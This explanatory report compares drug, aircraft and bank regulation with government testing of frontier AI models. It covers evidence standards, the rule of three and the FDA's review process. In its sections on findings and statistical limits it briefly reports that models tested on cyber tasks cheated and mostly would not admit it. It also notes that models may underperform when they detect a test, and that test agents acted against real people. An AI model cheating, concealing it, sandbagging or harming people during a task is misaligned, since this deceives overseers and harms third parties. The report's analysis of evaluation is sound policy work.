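# What drug, aircraft and bank regulation suggest about credible government testing of frontier AI

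## What makes a government safety finding credible

A government safety finding is a public body's conclusion about the danger that a private company, or something it makes, poses to other people. Governments have made such findings about drugs, aircraft and banks for decades, but about AI models only since late 2023. In each case officials review technical evidence, some of it their own and much of it the company's, and then state a conclusion that outsiders will rely on.

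A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US must test it on animals and then, in phases, on people. It sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers use them to decide whether to approve the drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the data to decide whether the firm may proceed.

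The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does something similar for aircraft. A manufacturer needs a type certificate, the agency's approval of a design, which is separate from its approval of each aircraft. Some of the manufacturer's own employees make findings on the agency's behalf, a practice called delegation. Even so, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compared nine oversight regimes, found government heavily involved at every step of aviation review, from writing the tests to judging the results.

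The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reviews firms that are already in business. In a stress test, its staff imagine a severe recession, estimate how much each large bank would lose, and work out how much capital the bank would have left. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else's.

Government testing of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, is much younger than drug, aircraft or bank regulation. The main testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and CAISI, a small US center inside the Commerce Department. Both depend largely on access that developers choose to give. AISI described itself in 2024 as "not a regulator" and left release decisions to the developers (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

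### Credibility and what it takes

A finding is credible when the people who bear the risk have good reason to believe it, even when it is unwelcome to the firm or the government. Those people are patients, passengers, depositors and, for AI, more or less anyone a model or its misuse could harm. Having good reason to believe a finding is a stricter test than trusting it, because people can misjudge the quality of a review.

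Outsiders mostly cannot check the evidence themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information about AI models rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. That is the reason for the clause about unwelcome findings, since outsiders learn nothing from a "no problem" announcement that the reviewer would have made whatever the evidence.

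Statisticians measure the strength of a test result by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the product is dangerous divided by its probability if the product is acceptable. The ratio is the factor by which the result should multiply anyone's odds that the product is dangerous. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to attempts to provoke AI models into harmful behavior, and notes that a test that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models has a ratio of exactly 1, so running it gives no information about whether a model is safe. The same goes for the finding of a reviewer who is under pressure to reach one answer.

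Four things determine most of what a reviewer can find out: staff, access to data, time and the evidentiary standard. The reviewer needs enough people with the right skills. Those people may see only a model's answers to questions, or they may also see its internal workings and the developer's own test records. Time is the interval between getting the evidence and having to report a finding. The evidentiary standard sets what kind and amount of evidence is enough. Stein and colleagues use a slightly different list (independence, resources, competence, access), but time and the standard should be listed separately, because a large team with full access can still fail if it has two weeks, or if nobody has said what would count as passing.

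What the four resources achieve depends on two further conditions. One is the power to withhold approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the requirement to test and the power to refuse strengthen each other. A regulator who needs the results to decide has reason to police how the firm runs its tests. The firm tests more than it otherwise would because it expects the regulator's standard to be higher than its own, and a firm with other products in development wants to stay on good terms with the regulator. A drug company that doesn't submit a new drug for approval can't sell it, whereas a tester without the power to refuse approval relies on goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

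The other condition is independence from the government as well as from the firm. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House, and the center has stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The story gives no evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders now have less reason to trust the center's future findings.

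A subtler version of the problem arises when one office both writes the standard and applies it. A US executive order of June 2026 assigns both jobs to the director of the National Security Agency for a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake.

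### Three kinds of finding

The word "safe" blurs together three conclusions that need very different amounts of evidence. In rising order of difficulty:

1. The reviewer found a hazard.
2. The reviewer looked for a named hazard, under stated conditions, and did not find it.
3. The product is safe enough for its use.

Finding a hazard requires the least evidence because one confirmed case is enough to show that it exists. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, described an example from July 2026 in which AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. To establish that these models can cheat, AISI had to rule out a false alarm, such as a scoring error, but did not have to cover every task or know how often models cheat in ordinary use. Kaur calculates that if a test procedure raises a false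 alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behavior by 1/ε, so a 1% false-alarm rate multiplies the odds by 100. Limited resources make a reviewer less likely to find a hazard, but they do little to weaken the finding once someone else can reproduce it.

A single failure provides little evidence of how often a model fails. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used public set, and compares two possible rates of harmful answers, 1% and 0.5%. One harmful answer would be evidence for the lower rate, because a 1% rate predicts about five.

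When a reviewer reports that a named hazard did not turn up, the value of that finding depends mostly on the stated test conditions. These include which version of the model was tested, how many attempts were made, which tools were used, and how hard the testers tried to bring out what the model can do (elicitation). The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its methods need much more work before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often the procedure brings it out. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a model is harmless or the test was too weak to reveal the danger. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never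 report the rate.

Finding a product "safe enough for its use" requires much more. The reviewer needs a negative result for each hazard that matters, grounds for thinking the list of hazards is close to complete, some knowledge of how people will use the product, and a judgment about how much risk its benefits justify. Drug reviewers can attempt this partly because, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, drug hazards are mostly familiar. Liver damage, for instance, has a large research literature and established measurements. AISI has never claimed to find an AI system safe enough for its use. It said in 2024 that its goal was not to designate any system as "safe", and *Early lessons* judged the science "too nascent" for certification.

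### What a clean record can prove

The negative finding has a statistical floor, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a product fails on any one trial with probability p. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Now a reviewer runs n trials and sees no failure. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p so high that a clean run would have happened less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the solution of

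(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) brought it to surgeons at a time when surgeons were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The paper recommends the approximation for n above 30.

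If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The reviewer can say that the rate is probably no higher than about one in a hundred, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 1%, a million user requests of the same kind would produce 10,000 failures. Each tenfold improvement in the bound requires about ten times as many trials. By Kaur's exact figures, it takes 299 trials without a failure to support a bound of 1%, 2,995 for one in a thousand, and 29,956 for one in ten thousand. A model that fails once in a thousand tries would get through 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time.

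The 95% does not mean that the product has a 95% chance of being safe. The rule uses only the number of clean trials, and reviewers usually know more than that. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for including what the reviewer already knows, and warn that the cautious-looking bound can backfire when used in a later decision. For a new AI model, the estimated failure rate would fall if a predecessor had a long clean record and rise if it had failed.

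Two assumptions hold the rule up, and AI tests strain both of them.

The trials have to be independent, but test writers tend to produce groups of near-paraphrases, and a model that refuses one prompt in a group will probably refuse the others. In one of Kaur's examples, each group has 25 prompts with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, which reduces the effective sample to about 29% of its nominal size. Three hundred prompts without a failure then count as roughly 88, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%, though the correction is approximate. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adjusts each in light of the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. Published results are often hard to interpret in these terms. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined counts from several developers and found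 one that came from repeated runs of a single task and another that scored a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither count can be used directly in a formula for independent trials. A "0%" reported without a denominator and a rounding rule is even harder to interpret, because it may not mean zero failures.

The trials also have to resemble real use, because otherwise 3/n bounds the failure rate only on the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries were ordinary traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how much the prompts differ from real attacks, which is what matters for misuse. Models can also perform below their ability when they detect a test. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The AI Security Institute gave AI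 agents internet access during cyber tests to mirror an attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's tighter controls after those runs. They look like the right response, but they may also make the test less like a real attack.

### No agreed threshold

No law or official body sets a common threshold for how much evidence makes a safety finding credible. Statistics alone cannot determine one, because the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing a dangerous model as a hundred times worse than delaying an acceptable one. This regulator needs 915 clean trials to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish a rate of one in ten thousand from half that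 rate.

In AI, the testers do not share a method. The business publication Raconteur reports that safety institutes in different countries use different assessments, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about the mismatch between the British and American ones. As of September 2026, the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Brundage and colleagues have proposed four assurance levels for outside audits of AI companies, but they think the top two are not yet feasible.

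Any threshold therefore has to come from cases, which are hard to interpret. Stein and colleagues use cases to estimate how many staff an AI reviewer would need, but acknowledge that they describe what regimes have without measuring how well those regimes work. The FDA's headcount reflects what Congress and the drug industry have been willing to pay for, which could be more or less than credible review requires. Failures are easier to interpret. If a review missed a hazard, its combination of staff, data access and time was not enough for that product.

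## How the FDA reviews a new drug

Every year the FDA tells Congress how many hours its staff spent on drug review, how much companies paid toward the work and how often reviewers met their deadlines. These figures make drug review a good place to start estimating the resources a government needs to reach a safety finding.

An ordinary case is a company's new pill for high blood pressure, which millions of people might take every day for decades. FDA staff will usually have been involved for years by the time the agency decides whether the company may sell it.

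### Before the application

The company tests the pill on animals and then asks the FDA for permission to give it to people. The request, called an investigational new drug application, contains the animal results, a description of how the company makes the pill, and a plan for the first trial. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the trial may begin. If reviewers think the risk to volunteers is unreasonable, or don't have enough information to judge it, they impose a clinical hold, and the company has to answer their concerns before it can start. The agency aims to reply to 90% of those answers within 30 days. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 through September 2025, companies sent in 239 answers that year, and the agency had so far replied on time to 89% of those due.

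The review of plans for first-in-human trials may change. In June 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a pilot program in which outside institutions would work with companies on these plans and review them before they reach the agency (RAPS, *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*).

Human trials usually come in three phases. In Phase 1, the company gives the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to look for harm and find a tolerable dose. In Phase 2, it gives the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether the drug seems to work and at what dose. Phase 3 consists of the large trials, known as pivotal trials, that the company will use as its main evidence for approval.

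Companies and the FDA talk often between trial phases. Companies made about 5,200 meeting requests in fiscal 2025, compared with 157 original applications to sell a drug. Many of those requests concerned drugs that will never reach an application, so the ratio of 33 to 1 overstates the contact per application, but it shows how much of the agency's work comes early. The meeting at the end of phase 2 matters most because the pivotal trials come next. In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA tells companies to discuss by then, at the latest, how they plan to show that the drug works. A company can also ask for a written assessment of a particular trial design, which the FDA tries to return within 45 days. The agency received 133 such requests in fiscal 2025.

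Early involvement gives FDA reviewers two advantages over someone who first sees a finished product. They can object to a weak trial before anyone runs it, instead of finding out afterward that it can't answer the question. They also know which trials took place in the US, because a company needs permission to test an unapproved drug on people there, so the company can't easily leave out a trial that went badly.

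### From submission to decision

After the pivotal trials, the company submits its application for approval and pays its fee. Along with the company's conclusions, the application includes data on individual patients, such as their doses, blood pressure readings and side effects, and who dropped out and when. Companies supply these records in standard electronic formats, and FDA statisticians use them to rerun the company's analyses and try others the company didn't choose. In draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to specify their main analysis in advance, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results.

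For the first 60 days, the FDA checks only whether the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency refuses to file it and refunds 75% of the company's fee, under the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* rules. This keeps reviewers from spending months on an incomplete application.

A review team then divides the application by discipline. A project manager keeps the schedule. The other members usually include:

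- a medical officer, who judges whether the benefits and side effects matter to patients
- a statistician, who checks the trial design and reruns the numbers
- a pharmacologist or toxicologist, who reads the animal studies for hazards that trials could miss, such as cancer or birth defects
- a clinical pharmacologist, who looks at dosing, interactions with other drugs, and patients with poor kidneys or livers
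- chemists and other manufacturing specialists, who judge whether the factory can make the same pill every time

Specialists in drug safety, labeling and medication errors join the review when the application requires them. Each discipline writes its own review. A team leader brings these reviews together, and a more senior official signs the decision. For a new active ingredient, that official usually ranks above the division that did the work. Reviewers sometimes disagree with each other in writing.

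Meanwhile, inspectors visit a handful of the clinics that ran the trials, often those that enrolled the most patients or reported unusual results, and compare the patients' medical charts with the data the company submitted. Other inspectors may visit the factory. The clinic visits let the agency check whether the data describe real patients, which it cannot establish by reanalyzing the data. But a large trial may run at hundreds of sites, and the FDA trusts the records from most of them, relying on the threat of inspection and the penalties for fraud.

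If the application raises a hard question, the FDA may take it to an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss it in public and usually vote. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote. A routine blood pressure pill would probably not go to a committee.

At the end of its review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response" letter listing the problems. By law, the agency must refuse approval if the company hasn't run adequate safety tests or if there is too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, so a company that withholds data risks being refused. By the end of September 2025, the FDA had approved 76% of the priority applications submitted in fiscal 2024 and 68% of the standard ones in the first round of review. The rest had failed in that round or, in some cases, were still waiting for a decision. A company that gets a letter can fix the problems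 and resubmit, which starts a new review period of two or six months, depending on how much the FDA has to review.

The company still has obligations after approval. It must report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them. The agency can require further safety studies, and for some risky drugs it requires a program of special precautions, such as training for prescribers. The company also needs the FDA's consent before it makes major changes to how it manufactures the pill. In fiscal 2025, the agency received 3,454 supplements describing manufacturing changes, 1,667 of them for changes that required prior approval. The FDA thus approves one formulation made in one way, and a company that wants to alter it substantially has to seek approval again.

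### Staff and money

The latest figure for staff on human drug review is 5,153 full-time equivalents, from the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. A full-time equivalent is one person's paid working year, so this is an estimate of labor, not a head count. The total covers work on drugs and biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies, and includes lawyers, managers and a share of the agency's IT and personnel staff.

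The Office of New Drugs, where the medical officers work, has the largest share, about 1,310 staff-years. The office that houses the statisticians and clinical pharmacologists has about 600, and the manufacturing reviewers' office has about 440. About 270 more go to surveillance and epidemiology, which means looking for harm in drugs that people already take. The center that handles vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products has about 1,100.

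The FDA reports spending an average of 7,849 staff hours on an application for a novel drug or a biological product, and 2,922 on other new drug applications, such as those for a new form of an existing drug. At 2,080 working hours a year, reviewing a novel drug takes just under four staff-years. If those averages held for all 157 applications of fiscal 2025, the reviews would take about 400 staff-years, or 8% of the total labor.

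That is a surprisingly small share. The other 92% pays for meetings, oversight of human trials, thousands of changes to drugs already on sale, safety monitoring, research, policy and general administration. Both figures, 5,153 people and four, would mislead someone who wanted to build an FDA for another product. The agency doesn't assign 5,000 people to each drug, but four people could not review a novel drug in a year without an institution that has already argued with the company about its trials and written down what a good trial looks like.

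Drug companies pay for most of the review through user fees, which Congress lets the FDA collect. Since October 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data has been $4,600,753, down from $4,682,003 the year before. Companies also pay an annual fee of $416,857 for each approved prescription product, up to five per application. The FDA collected $1.458 billion in these fees in fiscal 2025. Fees covered 77% of the program's $1.759 billion cost that year, and taxpayers covered the rest.

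Some features of the fee scheme limit the risk that reviewers will try to please the companies that fund them. A company pays the application fee on submission, whatever the FDA later decides. The fees are pooled, so no review team depends on a particular company's payment. Congress also requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of public money ($288 million in fiscal 2025) before it may use the fees, which prevents the government from shifting the whole cost to industry. By the FDA's count, about 43% of applications in fiscal 2025, weighted by the fee they would otherwise owe, were exempt from the fee or had it waived, mostly because the drug was for a rare disease.

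Approving more drugs does not raise the FDA's target for fee revenue. A formula in the law sets the target each year, from the previous year's base and adjustments for things like inflation, hiring and workload, and the agency then sets its fees to meet it. Annual fees on approved products have to supply 80% of the target, so more approved products should mean a lower fee for each one. Industry does have influence through the performance goals that come with the fees. The agency negotiates these goals with industry every five years, and most of them concern speed.

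### Time

The agency promises to act on 90% of standard applications for novel drugs within ten months, and on 90% of priority applications within six. Priority status is for drugs that would significantly improve treatment of a serious condition. Both periods start after the 60-day filing check, so the targets are about twelve and eight months from submission. Our blood pressure pill would have the twelve-month target. If the company submits a major new analysis during the review, the FDA can add three months.

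The FDA nearly always meets these goals. For novel drugs submitted in fiscal 2024, the latest year with nearly complete results, it acted on time on 38 of 40 priority applications (95%) and 27 of 29 standard ones (93%), with four more standard applications still under review and within their deadline. Of the 69 applications from fiscal 2025, only 22 had come due or had a decision by the end of September 2025, and the FDA met its goal on all 22.

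The FDA acts on time if it gives an answer by the deadline, even if the answer is no. In fiscal 2025, the median time to approval was 8.0 months for priority applications and 12.0 months for standard ones, so the typical approval came close to the deadline. This suggests that the deadline determines the length of a review at least as much as the difficulty of the drug does. The next section covers whether deadlines also make reviews worse.

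### What counts as substantial evidence

US law requires a company to show "substantial evidence" that its drug has the effect the company claims. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug works.

The FDA's regulations define "adequate and well-controlled" fairly exactly. The aim is to separate the drug's effect from anything else that could make patients look better, such as natural recovery, the placebo effect, or a doctor's optimism. So a trial needs a comparison group, a fair way of deciding who gets the drug (typically by chance), safeguards against bias (typically keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug), a reliable measure of the outcome, and a sound analysis. A well-designed trial can still fall short if it is carried out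 badly. In the draft guidance, the FDA gives the example of a trial whose main outcome is how far patients walk in six minutes, and whose patients can tell from side effects that they are taking the drug. Patients who know this may walk farther because they try harder.

The usual statistical threshold is a one-sided significance level of 0.025, which means that a drug that does nothing has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. For decades the agency generally expected two such trials. The chance that a useless drug passes both is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600.

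The likelihood ratio from the previous section measures how much evidence a second trial adds. Suppose a drug that works has a 90% chance of passing a trial, a common design target, and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance. One pass then multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.9/0.025 = 36, and two passes multiply them by 36 × 36 = 1,296. The table shows the result for a drug that seems unlikely to work and for one that already looks promising.

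| Chance that the drug works, before the trials | After one positive trial | After two positive trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 97.3% | 99.9% |

If a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial, one positive result still leaves a one-in-five chance that it is useless. A second trial adds much more for such a drug than for a promising one. The FDA gives no such calculation in its draft guidance, but it also says that a single trial at the 0.025 significance level may not be enough when the prior chance of success is low.

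Since 1997, Congress has allowed the FDA to approve a drug based on one trial if the agency finds that the trial and "confirmatory evidence" are together enough. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) reviewed the novel drugs approved from 2016 through 2024 and found that from 2017 on, the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

In February 2026, BioPharma Dive reported that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad had announced an end to the "two-trial dogma". One adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, previously the exception, would become the default. According to AJMC, a managed-care journal, the change will matter most for common diseases, since drugs for cancer and rare diseases were already more often approved on one trial. Our blood pressure pill would therefore be among the drugs most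 affected. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes former senior FDA officials who raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The consumer group Public Citizen noted that Makary and Prasad had predicted a surge in drug development without citing any evidence.

The draft guidance followed in June. It isn't binding, and the statute hasn't changed. The guidance describes two ways one trial can be enough. An ordinary good trial will do if strong confirmatory evidence supports it. That evidence generally comes from other well-controlled trials, for example of the same drug in a closely related disease or of approved drugs that work the same way. Without such support, the trial itself has to be "highly persuasive". It should measure something that matters, such as deaths or irreversible harm, enroll a broad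 population at several sites, have few dropouts, and give similar results across different outcomes and groups of patients. Early-phase data may then be enough confirmation. FDA divisions can still recommend a second trial, for instance when the first left out age groups that will take the drug.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the draft could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The firm also reads the draft as requiring confirmatory evidence that serves the same purpose as the second trial. On the figures above, that evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 36. Trials showing that five similar drugs all lowered blood pressure might well be that strong. An argument from biology is harder to assess because nobody has a good way to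 quantify its strength.

One trial can also guard against a chance result as well as two can, if it passes a much stricter threshold, 1 in 1,600 instead of 1 in 40. The stricter threshold doesn't protect against a flaw in the trial's design. The FDA acknowledges this in the draft, and adds that two identical trials may share the same flaw, so two different trials are more convincing than the same one run twice.

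The agency also openly relaxes its standard of evidence for deadly diseases that lack a good treatment. It may accept a looser significance level or a comparison with past patients instead of a control group, reasoning that delaying a drug that works can do more harm than approving one that doesn't. The standard is therefore less firm in practice than the law suggests. Still, a company knows before its pivotal trial roughly what it will have to show, and outsiders can look up what was required.

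### What 1,500 patients cannot show

All of this concerns whether the drug works. Safety has no equivalent of the two-trial rule. To approve a drug, the FDA has to decide that its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. It decides this case by case, based on the side effects found in the trials. Which side effects the trials can detect depends largely on how many people took the drug and for how long.

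The FDA refers companies to ICH E1A, a 1995 guideline from the international body that aligns drug rules across countries, for how many people should take a drug before approval. The guideline covers drugs like our pill, which are meant for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening. It sets the total at about 1,500 people, including those who took the drug only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should have taken it for six months and at least 100 for a year. Some applications for common diseases include more patients, and those for rare or deadly diseases often include far fewer.

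By the rule of three, if a side effect never appears among n patients, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/n. Applied to the guideline's numbers:

| Patients | Time on the drug | Highest rate that zero cases leaves open | Cases among a million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Any | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| 600 | Six months | 1 in 200 | 5,000 |
| 300 | Six months | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
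| 100 | One year | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |

So a drug could pass review with no cases of fatal liver failure in its trials and still cause it in one user out of a thousand. The chance that 1,500 patients would include no case is 0.999^1,500, or 22%. For a side effect that strikes one user in ten thousand, the chance is 86%. The last row is the most worrying for a pill that people take for decades, because harm that takes a year to develop could affect 3% of users without a single case among the 100 people who were watched for that long.

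Even these bounds are optimistic, because they hold only for people like those in the trials, which tend to leave out patients who are very old, pregnant or on many other medicines. They also assume that reviewers would recognize when the drug had caused a case. Liver failure in a healthy 50-year-old stands out, but a heart attack doesn't. If 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway and the pill raises this to 1.5%, the expected count would be about 22 heart attacks among 1,500 patients on the pill and 15 among 1,500 on placebo. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so reviewers probably couldn't tell whether the pill was responsible. Among a million users, the same increase would mean 5,000 extra heart attacks.

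The move to one trial could widen the gap. If a company drops its second trial and doesn't enlarge the first, fewer people take the drug before approval. With 750 patients instead of 1,500, the bound doubles to 1 in 250. The FDA says in the draft guidance that a trial big enough to prove that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe, in which case the agency may want a larger, longer or additional trial. It can also leave part of the safety question to studies after approval, when ordinary patients rather than trial volunteers bear the remaining risk.

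## What staffing and deadlines changed in drug review

Until 1992, taxpayers paid for drug review, and the FDA faced no penalty for missing a deadline. Companies and patients' groups had complained for years that the agency was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees for the FDA to spend on reviewers, and in return the FDA would act on nine out of ten applications by a fixed deadline. If it missed its goals, it risked losing the fees that paid many of its reviewers.

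The Act is about as close as drug regulation gets to an experiment on staffing and deadlines. But the FDA got more staff and tighter deadlines at the same time, so researchers have had to find ways to separate their effects.

### More reviewers, faster reviews

The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). User fees paid for much of this growth. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* lists an application fee of $100,000 for 1993 and $233,000 for 1996. The fee is $4.6 million today.

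The average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the median for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

Some of the drop in approval times would probably have happened anyway. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues note in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times were already falling by 1.7% a year. At that rate, the 33-month average would have fallen to about 28 months in ten years, so the earlier trend accounts for perhaps 5 of the 14 months saved.

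*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and Fendrick, 2003) estimated the effect of extra staff using 843 applications submitted from 1977 to 2000. Because the sample starts 15 years before the Act, it includes changes in staffing unrelated to fees. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff. The number of staff seemed to matter much more than whether companies or taxpayers paid for them.

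That result is only partly reassuring about user fees, because it concerns the speed of reviews, and a reviewer who wanted to please industry could be both fast and lenient. The 3.3-month figure also can't hold indefinitely. The drug center added 1,354 people between 1981 and 2005, which at that rate would have cut 45 months from reviews that averaged 33 months in 1991. The first few hundred reviewers presumably cleared a backlog, leaving later ones less waiting time to remove.

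### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadlines separately affected when the FDA approved drugs. In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues used data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug that was still waiting. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and twelve times as likely as in month eight. Before the Act, approval was less likely in month six than in month four or month eight.

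Standard drugs provide a better test because their deadline changed. It was 12 months at first, and approvals peaked in month 12. After 1997 it was 10 months, and approvals jumped in month 10. It's hard to explain this pattern without the deadline, although the drop after month 10 was too small to rule out chance.

It is harder to tell whether the rush made reviews worse. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* comparing drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. Of the deadline drugs, 14% later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. The study counted a drug as having such problems if it was withdrawn from the market or given a new black-box warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label.

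The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the agency's drug center, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group should have been small. The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli set out the agency's case in a letter to the journal. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many itself. He also released the raw data.

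KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline from 1993 to 2005, 15% had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few warnings could change the gap substantially. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap is 2 to 18 percentage points. If the deadline caused the entire gap, it accounts for about nine drugs with serious safety problems over 13 years.

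The 2012 paper re-examined the question with 337 drugs and more controls, including the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before the review deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts, and companies stopped selling some forms of them more often, though that last difference could be due to chance.

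Other differences between the two groups of drugs could explain some of this result. Many of those approved at other times had probably failed a first round of review and come back with better data, so the FDA had looked at them twice. Carpenter and colleagues partly address this by matching the deadline drugs to drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, when no deadline fell at that stage, and the result held. They suspect that the damage happens late in a review, when the FDA and the company should be settling the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks. Their data on advisory committees support this but are not conclusive.

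A second research group, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), found something similar for deadlines that nobody imposed. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* showed that approvals surge at the end of the month, before holidays and above all in December, which accounts for about 20% of them, compared with 8% if they were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of hospitalizations, life-threatening events and deaths. Cohen and colleagues call this "desk-clearing" and think reviewers become more lax as they try to finish.

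The evidence for a general decline in safety is weaker. *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval* (Wolfe, 2014) cites a study that found more black-box warnings and withdrawals since the Act. But the Government Accountability Office found little difference in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons, which was 3.1% for drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% for those approved from 1993 to 2000. Such before-and-after comparisons also reflect changes in how readily the FDA issues warnings.

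Approvals do bunch up just before deadlines, and the link between last-minute approval and later trouble has held up after a correction and in a larger sample. It is still unclear how much of that link the deadlines caused, because none of these researchers could assign deadlines at random. No other group seems to have settled the argument over the 2008 data.

### Patients who wait

Slow reviews hurt people too, but this harm gets less attention than the harm from a bad approval because a patient who dies while the FDA is reviewing a useful drug doesn't appear in any database of side effects. Berndt and colleagues complained that there was little evidence on whether the FDA was too fast or too slow.

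Some of the same economists, led by Tomas Philipson, later produced what is probably the best available estimate. They calculated that faster access to drugs under the Act was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm was 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that companies withdrew for safety reasons after review under the Act, which is two-fifths of the low estimate of the benefit.

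Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of selling drugs sooner and converted the money into years of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer. This makes the benefit less certain than it looks, because the conversion works only if what people pay for a drug reflects how much it helps them. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that the Act did more good than harm, even if deadlines made the reviews of several drugs worse. The staffing study also suggests that hiring more reviewers could speed up reviews without rushing them.

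### Vioxx and the limits of a good review

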